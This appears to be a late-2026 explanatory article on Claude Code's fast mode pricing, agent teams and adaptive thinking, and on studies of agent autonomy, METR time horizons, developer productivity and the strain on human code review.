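| Model | Fast mode added | Standard price | Fast price | Status | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7 February | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | Removed 29 June | $45.00 |
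| Opus 4.7 | 12 May | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | Removed 24 July | $45.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | Removal set for 30 November | $9.00 |
| Opus 5 | July | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | Research preview | $9.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | Out of preview since 15 October | $7.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | Available without a waitlist | $14.40 |

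The fall in price is slightly smaller than it looks, because models from Opus 4.7 onward split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens. The saving is still large, especially for agents that reread long conversations. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens. If fast mode doubles that price too, running the agent with 20 steps and 100,000 tokens of context would cost about $22 per hour saved, compared with $225 on Opus 4.6.

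Users can now choose between Opus 5.5 in fast mode and Fable 5.2 at standard speed for the same price per token, a choice they didn't have in February. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for Opus 5.5 on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE. On a hard bug, Fable 5.2 may save more time than Opus 5.5 in fast mode if it needs fewer attempts.

Fast mode on Opus 4.6 lasted less than five months, though the model is still available. On Anthropic's own API, fast mode requests to Opus 4.6 now run at standard speed and price without an error, so a developer who doesn't check the reported speed may not notice. Fast mode requests to Opus 4.7 fail instead.

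According to the release notes for 28 May, Max subscribers "now default to fast mode on Claude Opus 4.8". The weekly notes for Claude Code mention only that Opus 4.8 became fast mode's default model. The weekly notes are more likely to be right, since subscribers pay extra for fast mode and have to enable that spending.

At launch, developers had to join a waitlist to use fast mode through the API, and no outside cloud service offered it. Paying API customers can now use it on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 without special permission. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry now offer it too, but Amazon Bedrock still doesn't.

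### Who pays, and what happens at the limit

A Claude subscription doesn't include fast mode. Anthropic charges every fast mode token to usage credits, which cover use beyond the plan, even if the subscriber has plan allowance left. For individual subscribers, the monthly total of credits spent doesn't list fast mode separately, so its cost can be hard to see. API customers pay for fast mode tokens along with their other tokens.

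On Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode is off until an account owner enables it. Once a user turns it on in Claude Code, it normally stays on in later sessions, so someone who turned it on for an urgent bug may still be paying double days later. Administrators can make every session start with it off.

Fast mode has its own rate limit. When a Claude Code user reaches it, the session continues at standard speed and price, the lightning symbol next to the prompt turns gray, and fast mode returns after a cooldown. heise online's *Claude Code* described the same behavior at launch. If the user runs out of credits, the session continues at standard speed, but fast mode stays off until the user turns it back on.

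The fallback to standard speed keeps the work going but can add to the cost, because the two speeds have separate caches. With 150,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5, the switch to standard speed could cost 60 cents in uncached input, and the return to fast mode could cost up to $1.20 more.

Developers who call the API directly don't get this fallback automatically. Anthropic returns an error that includes how long to wait, and its programming libraries retry twice by default. Developers who would rather get a slower answer than wait have to program the fallback themselves. Fast mode also doesn't work with the Batch API, which processes non-urgent requests at half price.

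## How did long coding sessions change?

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled in the months before Anthropic released agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode. Usage records show no clear jump afterwards. The three features changed how programmers could run long jobs, but a better model and a larger context window arrived on the same day as agent teams and adaptive thinking.

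### Moving a website to a new framework

Suppose a company wants to move a 60-page website to a new framework, the ready-made code that programmers build a site on. Someone has to rebuild the shared parts, such as the login and the menus, then convert every page and fix whatever breaks.

In December 2025, a programmer would probably have given this job to a single Claude Code session running Opus 4.5. The agent would have converted the pages one after another, with the same thinking budget for a page of plain text as for one that takes payments. Its 200,000-token context window would have filled several times, and Claude Code would have summarized the older work each time. The programmer could have opened more sessions, but would have had to divide the pages and carry information between sessions by hand.

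After February, the same job could go like this. The times are invented.

| Stage | One agent, as before | With the three features | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the move and rebuild the shared parts | 1 hour | 1 hour | Claude decides how much to think at each step |
| Convert 60 pages | 8 hours | 3 hours | Three teammates convert 20 pages each |
| Fix what broke, with the programmer watching | 1 hour | 42 minutes | The lead runs in fast mode |

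Every page depends on the shared parts, so the lead rebuilds those before it starts the teammates. At eight minutes per page, each teammate takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to finish its 20 pages, and coordination takes another 20 minutes. Running tests takes up half of the hour-long last stage, and fast mode can't speed that up.

The agent team saves five hours, but the programmer wouldn't have needed to be at the computer for most of them. Fast mode saves only 18 minutes, all of which the programmer would have spent waiting. Adaptive thinking saves no time in this example, but if Claude judges the steps well, it makes fewer mistakes on the payment page and wastes less reasoning on the plain pages.

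### How the settings and the costs combine

Teammates that use the lead's model also use its effort level by default. If a programmer raises the lead from medium to high effort and then starts three such teammates, all four agents run at high effort. To avoid this, the programmer can write a role definition with its own effort level. Claude Code applies that level to teammates that run inside the lead's terminal window. In the example, the lead could plan at high effort while a "page converter" role works at medium.

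Speed is less flexible because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code fixes a teammate's model and fast mode setting when the teammate starts. The /model and /fast commands change only the lead, and they don't run while the user is viewing a teammate. Someone who wants a faster or cheaper teammate halfway through has to start a new one, which hasn't read any of the files. For the migration, it makes sense to start the teammates at standard speed, let them finish, and turn on fast mode only for the last stage.

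The cost increases from using a team and raising the effort level multiply. Suppose one agent at medium effort would do the migration for $60. If a team uses 50% more tokens and high effort adds another 20% to the bill, a team at high effort would cost $108.

| Setup | Fast mode at 6 times the standard price | Fast mode at 2 times the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, medium effort | $60 | $60 |
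| Team, medium effort | $90 | $90 |
| Team, high effort | $108 | $108 |
| Team, high effort, fast mode throughout | $648 | $216 |
| Team, high effort, fast mode for the last tenth of the tokens | $162 | $119 |

At the February price, using all three features throughout a session would cost almost 11 times as much as using one agent. Limiting fast mode to the part of the session that someone watches removes most of the extra cost.

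### How long does Claude Code work before someone steps in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

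The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. This conclusion is reasonable, but people may take weeks to give a new model harder work, so its effect could also look gradual.

The longest turns had become somewhat shorter again by mid-February. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work tasks. The data end around when the new features came out, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the features.

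Turn length would also be a misleading test of agent teams. In the migration example, the team cuts the conversion stage from eight hours to three. On a chart of turn lengths, this would look like a drop in autonomy, although the programmer delegated the same work. Anthropic makes a similar point about subagents, which can shorten turns by doing more at once.

#### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

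People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong.

Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Fast mode can help with part of that 17%, but it can't save much time on most turns. Even if Claude spent all of a 45-second turn writing output, fast mode would save at most 27 seconds.

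Claude also stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A programmer who leaves a long job running may return to find it waiting for an answer.

Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes came before the February features.

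### What people use long sessions for

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a longer period, from October 2025 to April 2026, and draws on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. A model classified the transcripts, and Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed.

In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to around 10 actions by Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Users who knew their subject well got 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

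The mix of work changed a lot over the seven months:

| Kind of work | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Running and deploying software | 14% | 21% |
| Data analysis and writing | About 10% | About 20% |

Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the February features, because it compares months and several new models came out in the period. The mix of Claude Code users was also changing, with managers, salespeople and lawyers among the fastest-growing groups outside software. When a lawyer uses it to analyze contracts, the share of sessions spent fixing code falls even if code breaks just as often.

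The study doesn't count agent teams separately. Its nearest category is sessions whose main purpose was to orchestrate other agents or automated pipelines. Together with testing, these made up 5% of the total. Teams could be used in a larger share of sessions, because a session that built a new feature with three teammates would probably count as building. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity, but this should exclude few agent teams because they form only in interactive sessions.

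### How much of the change came from a better model?

METR, an organization that tests AI models' abilities, provides the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

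In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. Of the 19 METR tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

The size of the increase is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the two intervals overlap heavily. METR had too few very long tasks to measure a model this strong, and later warned that its figures above 16 hours from those tasks were unreliable.

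A model with a 12-hour time horizon can do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it usually finishes them much faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

METR's tests are useful here because agent teams almost certainly had nothing to do with the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task counts as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem. Opus 4.6 got much better at this kind of work, which a team can do little to speed up. Adaptive thinking might have contributed if METR used it.

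The website migration is more like the math problems. Converting 60 pages takes one agent eight hours, but most of the pages don't depend on each other. A programmer could have split the work among several sessions of an older model, and the rise in the time horizon provides little information about how well that would have gone.

Cotra thinks that this distinction fades as projects grow. People can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a job that takes a month usually has parts that several people can build at once, and a job that takes years almost always does. So a model that reliably does 80 hours of work might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to fall short in many cases, because people benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole project that a list of tasks can't fully capture. Dividing a six-month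 project cleanly enough for agents without that sense might take two months.

#### METR's results in November 2026

By November, models had improved much further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This figure isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because at that rate of doubling, 12 hours in February would have become roughly 70 by November. The new tasks must therefore be considerably harder for their length.

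Results on real work may be weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks, which work on a company's half-documented website usually lacks. However, Naam tests extrapolations, which are easier to dispute than METR's own measurements.

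### How much came from more room?

The 1M-token context window would also have helped with the migration. If each converted page added 15,000 tokens to the conversation, a 200,000-token window would fill up after 13 pages, while a 1M-token window would hold all 60. One agent could then convert the last page with its work on the first still in context.

Keeping everything is expensive, since the agent rereads it at each step. If each page takes ten requests, the amounts look like this at Opus 4.6's cached price of $0.50 per million tokens:

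| Arrangement | Tokens reread | Cost of rereading |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one conversation for all 60 pages | 275 million | $137 |
| Three teammates with 20 pages each | 95 million | $47 |
| One agent, new session after every 20 pages | 95 million | $47 |

In this example, a team costs less than one very long session, but a single agent would save as much by starting a new session twice, and context compaction would have a similar effect. A programmer who switched to a team and saw a lower bill could therefore wrongly credit the team. Several agents are needed only to finish the pages sooner.

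### Which comparisons can't separate the causes?

Most before-and-after accounts from early 2026 involve at least two of these changes at once. Vanik's logs cover the introduction of the new model and adaptive thinking, and Carlini may have changed his harness between models. A programmer who moved from one Opus 4.5 session in January to an Opus 4.6 team in March changed the model, the number of agents, the thinking mode and the context window.

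Measuring what one feature contributes requires keeping the model fixed and changing only that feature. The controlled studies of subagents changed only the number of agents, and Anthropic's tests on long texts changed only adaptive thinking. Neither found a large, consistent gain. Fast mode's effect is easier to isolate because it should affect only speed.

### Did programmers finish more software?

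*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that other programmers normally review before it is merged into the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor, another AI coding tool, and later of Claude Code.

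The company reached its target in April 2026. The researchers estimated how much of the rise came from AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use it, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the original level. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The new pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

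The gain for AI users at this company wasn't clearly larger after Opus 4.6 came out in February, or after Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Developers there should have been among the first to notice if the February release had transformed long coding work, so this is evidence against a large effect. It is weak evidence because the records don't show which model each developer used and cover only about three months after the release.

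The gain was largest in code repositories created since 2022 and very small in old ones. This matters for jobs like the migration, because websites that need a new framework are usually old.

#### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't, and counted commits, the sets of changes programmers save as they work. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

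Software releases rose by only about 30%. Quartz (2026) gives some of the stages in between for the interactive tools:

| Stage | Increase with interactive tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% |
| Commits | 140% |
| Code submitted for review | 65% |
| Finished releases | 20% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because a model can write long code where short code would do. But the gain also shrinks at every later stage, and other people have to look at the work at the last two. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, while total app use didn't rise.

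Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI work and human work substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace any of the other. In a standard economic formula, with the simplifying assumption that both count equally, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of work done with AI, H is the human work around it, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. A and H both start at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise output by only 26%. If the human part became 50% more productive with A still at 2.8, output would rise by 80%. A company in this position gains much more from faster review and testing than from a faster agent.

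### Why human review becomes the limit

In the migration example, one agent finishes a page every eight minutes. If a programmer needs ten minutes to review each page, unreviewed pages already pile up with one agent, and adding more agents makes them pile up faster. Reviewing all 60 pages takes ten hours whether one agent converts them in eight hours or a team does it in three.

Something similar happened at He and colleagues' company, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the 2025 announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers approved changes without comment increasingly often. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

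So far, the lighter review at that company hasn't produced an obvious rise in faults. Developers didn't undo more changes than before, and fixes after merging stayed level. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough. But both measures include only problems that someone noticed, and the code from spring 2026 had been in use for at most a few weeks when the data ended.

People can review less without approving blindly if tests catch problems such as a page that no longer loads, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the login and the payments. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look for where people spend too much time and see how AI could help there. For many companies, that probably means improving their tests before adding more agents.

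### What developers say about running many agents

Osmani is enthusiastic about agent teams but also details their dangers. He thinks the most productive developers now plan the work, hand it to several agents and check on them every five or ten minutes, instead of guiding one agent through each step. He also argues that an agent writes better database code when it sees only that code than when it handles the whole program.

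He warns mainly about mistakes that are harmless one at a time. A programmer who writes code slowly notices when the same function appears twice, because the mess becomes annoying to work with. With many agents, nobody feels that annoyance, so duplicated functions and unnecessary layers pile up until a new feature no longer fits. The tests may not help, since agents wrote those too. Shared problems also grow, because a test that fails at random is a nuisance to one developer but can hold up forty agents at once.

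Osmani therefore bases his limit of three to five agents on how many a person can properly review. He also suggests replacing an agent that has failed three times on the same error, and having people decide on the architecture and what not to build.

Written instructions matter more when several agents follow them. Osmani cites ETH Zurich research on files of project rules for coding agents. Files written by developers raised success rates by about 4%, while those written by a model lowered them by about 3% and added more than 20% to the cost. For the migration, the programmer would do better to write the conversion rules than to ask the lead agent for them, because a wrong rule would affect all 60 pages.

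### Later tools for parallel work

Anthropic now offers several other ways to run Claude Code sessions in parallel. In its manual, Anthropic suggests checking whether a lighter option is enough before setting up a team. It distinguishes the options mainly by who coordinates the work.

| Tool | Who coordinates | What it does that agent teams don't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent view | The user | Shows all background sessions on one screen, including which ones need an answer |
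| Dynamic workflows | A script | Follows a plan written down in advance, and can have subagents check one another's findings |
| Cross-session messaging | The user, with Claude passing messages | Connects sessions that the user started separately, even on other machines or in the cloud |
| Worktrees | Nobody, since they only separate files | Give each session its own copy of the project |
| /batch | Claude | Splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree |

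Agent view suits unrelated jobs. A programmer can assign a bug to one session and a report to another, then come back when the screen shows that one needs input. Each session moves into its own worktree before editing files. The sessions report only to the user, although Claude can pass findings between them with cross-session messaging.

With a dynamic workflow, the script determines what happens next, so the plan doesn't rely on the lead agent to assign each task or detect that one is stuck. This makes a workflow more predictable than a team but less able to change course when an agent finds something unexpected. In Li and colleagues' tests, dynamic workflows solved fewer short tasks than a single agent did.

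In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a further stage where an agent works through a backlog or runs on a schedule, and a person steps in only when something fails. Claude Code can already run sessions on a schedule in the cloud, but it can't run agent teams that way.

For the website migration, /batch now looks like a better fit than an agent team, though the programmer would still have to review 60 pages. Once the shared parts are ready, the agents building the pages have little to discuss, and separate worktrees keep them from overwriting each other's files. A team would make more sense for the shared parts if the agents rebuilding the login and the menus have to agree on how the two connect.
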